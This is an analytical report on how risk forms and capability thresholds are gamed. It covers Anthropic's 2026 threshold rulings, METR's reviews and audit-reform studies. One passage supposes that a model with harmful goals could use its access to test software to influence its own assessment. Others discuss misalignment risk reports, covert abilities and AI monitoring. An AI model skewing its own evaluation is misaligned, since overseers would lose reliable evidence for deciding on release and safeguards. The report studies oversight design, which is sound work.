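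Copying one answer to several questions can make errors harder to notice without increasing their average number. Suppose ten questions ask about the same fact, and a user has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. If she answers them separately and her errors are independent, she will make an average of half an error per set. A wrong answer will usually contradict the other nine, so a reviewer can notice the conflict. If the software copies one answer to all ten questions, the average is still half an error, but there is a 95% chance of no errors and a 5% chance of ten. The copied answers all agree even when they are wrong, so a reviewer has no conflict to notice.

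The same feature could help someone game the forms, because she would have to enter a false answer only once. It would also weaken one of the more practical ways to detect gaming. In Colombia, identical answers from unrelated families helped researchers find falsified records, but identical answers are normal on a platform that copies them automatically. Reviewers would need a log that separates the answers people entered from those the software filled in.

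An AI assistant might also lean toward the answer that the user wants. Both platforms let users instruct the assistant freely, so they could ask it to present the company favourably. Kekatos and colleagues propose having the same model answer ten questions twice, once as a neutral consultant and once as an adviser who favours the company, and comparing the answers. A gap between the two sets would show how easily users could steer the assistant, but not how many do so.

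They also scored 13 compliance tools on features that limit these problems, such as separate approval of each copied answer and automatic checks against technical data. Their own two platforms scored among the lowest. They see this as a trade-off, because copying answers saves work for small companies that may have few staff. They assessed the other 11 tools from public information without trying them, so the scores are more useful as a guide to possible weaknesses than as a ranking.

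Kekatos and colleagues recommend that users confirm a copied answer before it replaces an existing one or fills in a mandatory question, and that platforms record every use of AI in the process. Their argument is about the design of cybersecurity software, and they did not measure what users do. AI deployment forms would face the same risk if companies filled them in with similar tools. CYBERFORT's 43 client companies and 109 users could provide a first test. The researchers plan to look for very quick favourable answers and for documents that support unusually many claims, but have not yet done so.

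## Capability thresholds at frontier AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models write their own deployment rules, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. The company that wants to release the model also makes the final judgement about whether it has reached that threshold. A threshold can depend on one question, such as whether the model could do a junior researcher's job. The developer has to infer the answer from test results, how hard its staff tried to draw out the model's abilities, and expert opinion.

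Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made two judgements about capability thresholds in 2026 that outsiders can follow in some detail. In February it ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research. In November it published its view that its newest model had not met a revised version of that threshold, then disclosed a day later that the company had. The published record contains no sign that anyone gave an answer they believed was false, but it shows how much the result depends on which evidence the company counts.

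### From test results to a ruling

A system card is a developer's public account of a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes how the company decided which safeguards the model needed. Specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, which a separate internal team criticised. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the decision.

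Some of the testers' choices were cautious because they made a high score more likely. They tested several versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and used the best score from any version. They ran each test of research ability 30 times and usually reported the highest score.

The result also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. In one test, the model had to make machine-learning code run faster, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one. The standard result must therefore have been below 214-fold, which is short of the 300-fold threshold.

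A developer could stay under a threshold by putting less effort into the test, without falsifying anything. Canada's form has a similar weakness, since a department that never investigates a risk gets the lowest score for it. Anthropic made the extra effort in this case and published the higher figure.

Developers can change their thresholds. In a trial of biological risk, experts with PhDs used the model to help write a difficult virology protocol, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important signal of growing ability. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considers closer to the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory. If users of a future model averaged three failures, that result would have counted as a signal under the old threshold but not under the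 new one.

The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. But the trials for successive models also gave people different amounts of time.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Failures fall as the time increases, and Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than its predecessor.

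Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming problems, just short of the 22.5 that would have counted as a pass. Anthropic had already adopted the safeguards that a pass would have required, so it had little to gain from a fail, even though a score so close to the cut-off might look suspicious.

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results, sometimes under time pressure. The company warns that a model with harmful goals could use such access to influence its own assessment. It judged the risk insignificant for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of such goals, but it expects staff to be increasingly tempted to accept code they do not fully understand.

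### Sixteen members of staff

In February, Anthropic's research threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer help rule out that it had this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

Survey respondents judged whether the model, with three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools, would have a better than even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Five initially gave answers suggesting it might meet the threshold.

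| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted all five. Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their view, such as that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reports that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

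METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that relied on this survey. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, because one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. That may be right, but the reply still was not a "no". METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

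The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, also criticizes the survey's answer options. The lowest-probability answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 45%, the survey would have produced the same result as if they had all put it at 1%. Anthropic used this result to argue that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but a 45% chance of crossing the threshold would be poor support for that. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

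The wording may also have encouraged staff to answer "no". The survey's title mentioned the safety level at issue, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these problems minor and thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose. But the 16 respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and in an experiment by Murrie and colleagues, a short meeting with a lawyer was enough to shift forensic psychologists' scores.

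The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers had implied a higher risk. The checks could therefore reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it. Some of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder standard than the real one. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

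Anthropic's choice of respondents is harder to fault. Earlier surveys focused on the staff who used Claude most, while this one included people in general research and infrastructure roles. Heavy users may work on tasks that are unusually easy to automate, so their answers could exaggerate how widely the model could replace researchers. But people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and said it hoped to survey a wider range of staff. METR doubts that even experienced users can judge this well, because programmers in its own trials were poor at estimating how AI affected their work.

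METR also questioned what a correct answer would prove, because a model might be unable to replace a researcher entirely but still run every experiment, write all the code and analyse the results while people chose the direction. That could speed up AI development enormously without crossing the threshold. Anthropic treated automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

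Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based much of its agreement on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of science. If it had had only the risk report to rely on, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its method could not have established it and might give the same answer for a model much closer to the threshold.

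Anthropic had less reason than usual to prefer finding that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, because crossing it would have required little more of the company. Opus 4.6 already met the required security standard. Anthropic would also have had to explain in writing how it was managing the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals, but it had already promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 within days of the model's release. The formal models predict little distortion when so little changes at the cut-off. Anthropic also wrote that the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model, and that it expected models to cross it in the near future.

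### One threshold, two answers in November

The next determination came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and amended its registration statement the next day for an offering worth up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

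*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 with a filing the company made a day later. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met its threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the filing, it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

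By then, a developer could meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have a single model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to see, or expect to see, its models improve at twice the baseline pace. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of that speedup, and the trend must be likely to lead to even faster progress. This second test covers the danger that METR thought the February argument had missed, because the pace of progress can double long before a model can replace the whole research staff.

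| What is under assessment | Standard | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | One model could replace all research staff | Anthropic says it does not seem close |
| Progress so far | Twice the baseline pace | METR estimates about 1.9 times |
| Expected progress | Twice the baseline pace | Anthropic says the threshold is met |

All three answers can be true at once. A company that assesses each model separately might keep finding that none of them can replace its researchers, even as the models together make its research much faster. A company that waits for observed progress will also notice the acceleration late, because the research behind a new model is finished before anyone can measure the improvement. In an earlier amendment to the filing, on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to identify an acceleration until after it had happened.

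The two documents also have different readers. A company must warn investors about risks in a prospectus and may be sued over what it leaves out, while a system card accompanies a product launch. That might affect the emphasis, but the two ways of meeting the threshold are enough to explain why the answers differ.

Expectations are much harder to check than test results. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Here Anthropic used its judgement cautiously, declaring a threshold met earlier than the observed evidence required. But another developer could use an equally private forecast to argue that it had not met a threshold it seemed to have crossed.

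### How fast is twice as fast?

Even measuring the observed pace takes a lot of judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit's staff examined internal company data and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

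Figures in Bot Mutiny's blog post about the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and in Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) show how the estimate depends on the inputs.

| Models and method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
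| METR's figure, with newer unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's figure, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's figures under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The first two rows differ because METR had data on models that Anthropic had not yet released. Someone with data only on public models would have placed Anthropic further from the threshold. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the third row: the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

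METR warns that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The estimate of 1.9 also relies on Anthropic's own index of test results, which covers tasks that are easy to check. Models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade.

The developer must then decide how much of the speedup comes from AI. METR guesses about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the earlier pace, and the actual pace is about 1.6 times that. Anthropic's policy calls for comparing current progress with both the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without much help from AI and the progress it would expect now without such help. On these rough figures, the company is close to doubling its past pace but well short of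 doubling the pace it would have reached without AI.

Staff opinion is no easier to interpret than it was in February. Infobae reports that in informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount.

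A cut-off can also hide how close a case is to it. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it would also have fit a factor of 1.3. METR said publicly that Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

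In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, the nonprofit METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by that date. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read the new assessment as showing that Anthropic had now crossed it, a view the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Well-informed people can therefore disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, even when they have much the same evidence and no motive to prefer one answer.

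### From fixed thresholds to written argument

Anthropic had meanwhile changed the role of thresholds in its policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, less than three weeks after the Opus 4.6 system card. The new version mainly contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and regular risk reports. The safety levels that had organised the earlier policy now appear in an appendix.

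The risk reports set out arguments for readers to examine. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the section on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) makes eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Separate parts cover the argument's limitations and Claude's review of it.

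Thresholds still exist in this system, but meeting one has fewer automatic consequences. Anthropic wrote in the November filing that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the research threshold. Its policy does describe plans for that stage, including recording all critical development activity, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and testing deployment safeguards more thoroughly. The policy also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to those unilaterally.

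The argument for this approach is that a fixed threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it, and in February Anthropic's tests could no longer do that. A written case can combine evidence that does not fit on one scale, and it can also make the cut-off matter less. Anthropic had promised sabotage reports for all its more capable models so that the safeguard would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of their abilities. If a company writes the report regardless of the assessment, nobody can avoid the work by rating a model lower.

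A written argument, unlike a pass, also lets critics assess each claim separately. METR agreed with the February report that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was uncertain whether that was enough to consider the risk low. A reader who saw only "threshold not crossed" could not have known that the disagreement was about the step from limited capability to low risk.

The main objection to the new system is that an argument does not constrain the developer, who both writes it and decides whether it is good enough. The first version of the policy, in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, describes this commitment, which has since been removed, as the only one that really constrained the company. In May, when Opus 4.6 had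 been in public use for about three months, METR published its finding that the February argument was inadequate. METR agreed with the argument's conclusion, so the delay may have done no harm, but a reviewer who found a dangerous error at that point would have been too late to prevent the release.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that the August document several times concedes a version of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the power to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

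Published thresholds can change, however. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level, with detailed warning signs, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level with only general thresholds for the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had published that revision, but the main list of changes did not mention that the promise had been removed.

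A developer that writes its own rule can therefore change the rule, the evidence or the argument. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy moves much of the company's judgement into the argument, so outsiders can see more of that judgement but have less to hold the company to. Anthropic may revise the policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that the company is considering changes to preserve human control over the development of new models. Anthropic also said it did not expect to be able to let Claude create its successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

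### Outside access to the inputs

Reviewers can judge an argument better if they can see the evidence behind it. METR gained more access to Anthropic during 2026, but the public could not check METR's conclusions any better than before.

| METR's review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| February risk report, automated research | The report, a private supplement and written answers | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
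| August risk report, misalignment | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The second of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly brief and drew only on the company's internal report. After hearing from Anthropic, the reviewers made small changes to wording and clarity but did not alter their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

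As in the February review, the assessors accepted the low rating but not the reasons for it. This matters for the next model because limited ability is the one safeguard that disappears as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version of its report, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

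The acceleration assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material included the forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its determination five days later.

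Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the danger that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is plausible for research methods but weaker for a number such as an expected rate of progress, because rivals would learn less from it about how to speed up their own work. However, METR says some of the evidence is hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

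METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for these reviews, but developers give it free access to their models, and it needs their permission to see internal data. It therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with them, although its criticisms of the February and August reports suggest that it was willing to risk annoying this developer.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement for some assessors in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and the company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights. McCandlish described the acceleration assessment as separate from this arrangement, and Jurkovic and colleagues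 did not have the new access either.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The scope could matter as much as the redactions, because an assessor who can examine a model's test results but not how the company uses it internally can say little about whether the model is speeding up research. These assessors also depend on agreements with the companies they assess, whereas bank examiners answer to a public authority with legal powers.

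An assessor embedded in the company could still change which inputs reach the final judgement. METR saw the February survey questions only after 16 people had answered them and Anthropic had ruled on the model. An embedded assessor could ask for a wider range of answers before the survey went out, or insist that the company also question the people who had answered "unlikely".

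## Trials of audits and design changes that limit manipulation

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat each chose and paid their own pollution auditor, which gave them even more influence over their auditors than AI developers have over embedded assessors. Researchers and the state regulator tested the effect of removing that influence.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and smoke, and reports to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an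 audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost around 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year trial at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four changes:

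- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some of these factories, which made it possible to compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

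Under the old system, the auditors' figures bunched just below the legal limits. For dust from boilers, auditors placed 73% of factories between 75 and 100% of the limit and 7% above it. The colleges found 19% of factories just under the limit and 59% above it. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would also have bunched just under the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
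|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

In Gujarat, the new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms volunteering for the trial. At least in Gujarat, much of the bias disappeared when the incentives changed, although psychologists had argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

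About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely rose.

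The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded the pollution limit by up to half, but in more than 70% of cases where it emitted over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The best evidence is for the accuracy bonus, which began a year after the other changes. When it started, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after allowing for earlier trends. The evidence for the repeat visits is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old system if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients.

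The trial does not show the separate effects of random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still file a false report, and if factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get work.

The Gujarat result carries over best to inputs that can be measured again, as dust can, such as an AI system's error rate for each group of clients or the share of its decisions that staff review. It carries over less well to ratings of the system's effect on people's dignity, because a second assessor can offer only another opinion. Canadian departments choose the experts who review their assessments. The nearest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be for the Treasury Board Secretariat to assign and pay those experts, and to have another team repeat some of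 the department's tests without notice.

### Moving exam marking out of the school

For many years, teachers marked the Regents, New York's statewide high school exams, for students at their own schools. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined about 1.6 million of these exams from 2004 to 2010. They estimate that teachers inflated 44% of the scores that would have fallen just below a pass mark, or nearly 6% of all scores.

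The state already had rules to make marking accurate. Two teachers rated each essay independently, and schools had to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64, just short of the main pass mark of 65. But both teachers came from the student's school, and the re-marking rule covered only narrow failures, so a paper that a teacher had wrongly marked at 65 remained a pass. Anthropic's follow-up to its February survey was one-sided in the same way.

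Newspapers exposed the bunching in February 2011. The state banned second marking before that June's exams, and in June 2012 New York City moved the marking of some exams from 164 high schools to central sites.

| Share of scores just below 65 that teachers inflated | Schools that moved marking in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010, old rules | 73% | 62% |
| June 2011, second marking banned | 17% | 13% |
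| June 2012 | 0.4% | 12% |

By June 2013, when every school in the city used central marking, the inflation had disappeared. Publicity, as well as the ban, may have contributed to the drop in 2011. The 2012 comparison has fewer confounding factors, because both groups of schools had been through the same scandal and followed the same ban. The city did not choose the 164 schools at random, but their students' earlier test scores were similar to those elsewhere.

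New York never tried central marking of the Regents exams without the ban, so it is unknown whether central marking alone would have been enough. However, the state centrally marked its maths and English tests for younger students, which also had important cut-offs, and those scores showed no bunching.

Teachers do not seem to have inflated scores for personal gain. In an experiment that paid bonuses to staff at randomly chosen schools for better results, teachers at those schools inflated 41% of the scores just below a pass mark, compared with 44% at the other schools. The practice persisted mainly where the same teachers stayed, and Dee and colleagues think many were trying to spare students the consequences of failing. An agency that removes a project team's bonus for launching on time should therefore not expect the team's answers to become accurate, because the team may still want to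 protect a colleague's work.

### When a successor will see the file

An assessor may also report more honestly if somebody else will soon take over the case. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina that recommended moving each business client to a new loan officer after three years. The officer recommended how much to lend and rated the client's risk each month from 1 (lowest) to 5, so a high-risk rating could make the officer's earlier advice look bad.

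Officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative during the first two years. By the end of the second year, clients rated 2 were no more likely to default than clients rated 1, after Hertzberg and colleagues controlled for other banks' ratings of the same firms. By the end of the third year, when a handover was near, clients rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The change appeared even when the client stayed with the same officer, so expecting a successor seems to have been enough to cause it. Ratings that a computer calculated without the officer's judgement showed no such pattern.

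Officers had good reason to reveal bad news before their successors did. Those who downgraded a client in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms, but the reduction was two to four times larger if a successor exposed the problem. Successors who reported the problem within six months saw no such reduction.

This helps explain why the second officers at the Swiss banks had less effect. They approved ratings from a file that the first officer had largely written. A successor in Argentina, by contrast, met the client and would soon share responsibility for the loan. Gujarat also had a three-year limit, but factories chose the next auditor, who therefore had the same incentive to be lenient as the last.

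Rotation also has a drawback, because a new officer has to learn about the client from the beginning. Hertzberg and colleagues could not test whether moving clients sooner or later than three years would have worked better. Many AI systems change so much in three years that a successor would be assessing a different product. A department could instead change assessors between the design-stage form and the pre-launch form. The first assessor would then know that someone else would check whether the promised safeguards existed.

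### Scoring rules that allow for faking

An agency can also change how much each answer counts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya, where some lenders judge borrowers by how they use their phones. Participants installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and use of other apps.

The researchers first measured how easily people could change each habit by offering them small payments, such as 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening. Outgoing texts were easier to fake than calls, and simple totals were easier to fake than complicated measures such as how much the length of someone's calls varies. They then built a scoring rule that gave less weight to the habits people could fake easily.

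To test the rule, researchers offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and could move sliders to find out what different behaviour would earn. Disclosing the formula reduced the accuracy of standard rules by an average of 23%, and that of the adjusted rule by about 8%.

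The method relies on estimates of how easily people can fake each answer. No agency is likely to pay its own assessors to falsify forms to get good estimates, but rough ones may be enough. The 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, gives the errors that their model of behaviour predicts for the rule that estimated income.

| Rule for guessing income | Typical error if secret | Typical error if public |
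|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Adjusted, using survey answers about faking | $3.58 | $3.64 |
| Adjusted, using the payment experiment | $3.58 | $3.59 |

Publishing the rule that predicted intelligence made little difference under any version. Simply asking people how they would respond to payments achieved about 80% of the predicted improvement. A government could similarly ask experienced reviewers which checklist items are easiest to slant.

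The Kenyan researchers knew their participants' incomes from a survey, so they could check whether lowering a weight improved the guesses. Nobody has a comparable record of the true risk of the AI systems that a government has assessed. Giving fewer points to effects that are hard to verify would make a form harder to game, but it could also make the form a less accurate measure of risk. An effect on people's dignity, for example, may be hard to verify and still be the most important thing about a system.

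### Eight changes to one form

Suppose a government receives 100 assessments a year on a form much like Canada's, with 65 risk questions. Twenty of the assessments place a system at a lower level than accurate answers would. Six of those 20 rate an impact too low, five count safeguards that the team will never build, five treat a risk as absent because nobody looked into it, and four get a plain fact wrong, such as whether the system uses personal data. Assessors gave three of the six low ratings to save work, two because they thought the form was too harsh, and one by mistake.

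These numbers and the costs in the table are invented, but they make it possible to compare eight changes to the form. A change counts as tested if someone made a similar one elsewhere and measured the result, as inferred if it follows from related evidence, and as proposed if only arguments support it.

| Change | Status | Wrong levels it might correct or prevent | Extra work per year |
|---|---|---|---|
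| Items that reviewers can check against evidence | Inferred | 7 | 100 days |
| Inherent risk scored before safeguards | Proposed; Australia uses it | 5 | 150 days |
| Unknown answers scored high | Proposed | 5 | 120 days |
| Requirements that rise gradually | Inferred | 3 | Mostly the redesign |
| A log of every draft | Inferred | 5 at first | 10 days |
| A blind second score for a random 20% | Tested in a similar form | 3, plus any deterrence | 100 days |
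| Recorded overrides with reasons | Inferred | 2, by bringing them into the open | 10 days |
| Weights set by people with no stake | Inferred | None of these 20 | 20 days |

The rows overlap, so their effects don't add up.

Making the items checkable would mean requiring a document for each factual answer and replacing broad ratings with narrower questions. "How badly could this affect clients' economic interests?" might become "How much money can one decision withhold, and how long does an appeal take?" If the documents correct all four factual errors and the narrower questions fix half of the low ratings, the change corrects seven forms. One extra day per form adds 100 days in total.

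The evidence for this change comes from comparing items that are easy to check with items that are hard to check. Forensic psychologists showed less allegiance on the instrument that mostly counted convictions, and New York's teachers inflated fewer scores in maths and science, where multiple-choice questions counted for more. But a 2001 chemistry exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions still showed some bunching, so checkable answers don't remove the problem if nobody from outside checks them.

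*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* specifies which file an assessor must inspect for each security control and describes what earns each score from 0 to 3. Its trials on five open-source projects examined whether the risk ratings fell when controls became stronger, but not whether an assessor who wanted a low rating would score the controls fairly.

Scoring inherent risk first would stop promised safeguards from lowering the level. The housing-benefit system with 95 risk points would stay at Level III however many mitigation points it had. This would correct the five forms that count safeguards the team will never build, but it would also raise the level for honest teams that earned a lower one with real safeguards. If there are ten such projects and the higher level adds 15 days to each, the change would add 150 days of work. Those teams would also have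 less reason to build safeguards early. A compromise would be to give credit only for safeguards that a reviewer has seen working.

If unknown risks were scored as the worst case, the five teams that never investigated would have to do so or accept the higher level. If 40 forms each had an unknown answer that took three days to resolve, the work would take 120 days in total. Teams could easily get around the rule by entering "no" instead of "don't know", so they would have to give evidence for a "no" as well.

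Requirements that rise gradually with the score reduce the gain from crossing a threshold, and loan officers at the European bank made little effort to improve ratings that already passed. Smoothing only the mitigation deduction on Canada's form would still leave one point that decides the level. If each of the 77 mitigation points took about 0.19 points off the housing system's score, the system would drop to Level II at the 57th point instead of the 62nd.

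The government would also have to make the requirements rise gradually with the score. It could, for example, make staff decide 2% of claims for every percentage point by which the score exceeds 25%. Staff would then decide 62% of housing claims at a score of 56.2%, and 46% at 47.8%. The full deduction would spare the department from deciding about 17% of claims instead of all of them. But claimants whose cases were decided by the machine might reasonably object.

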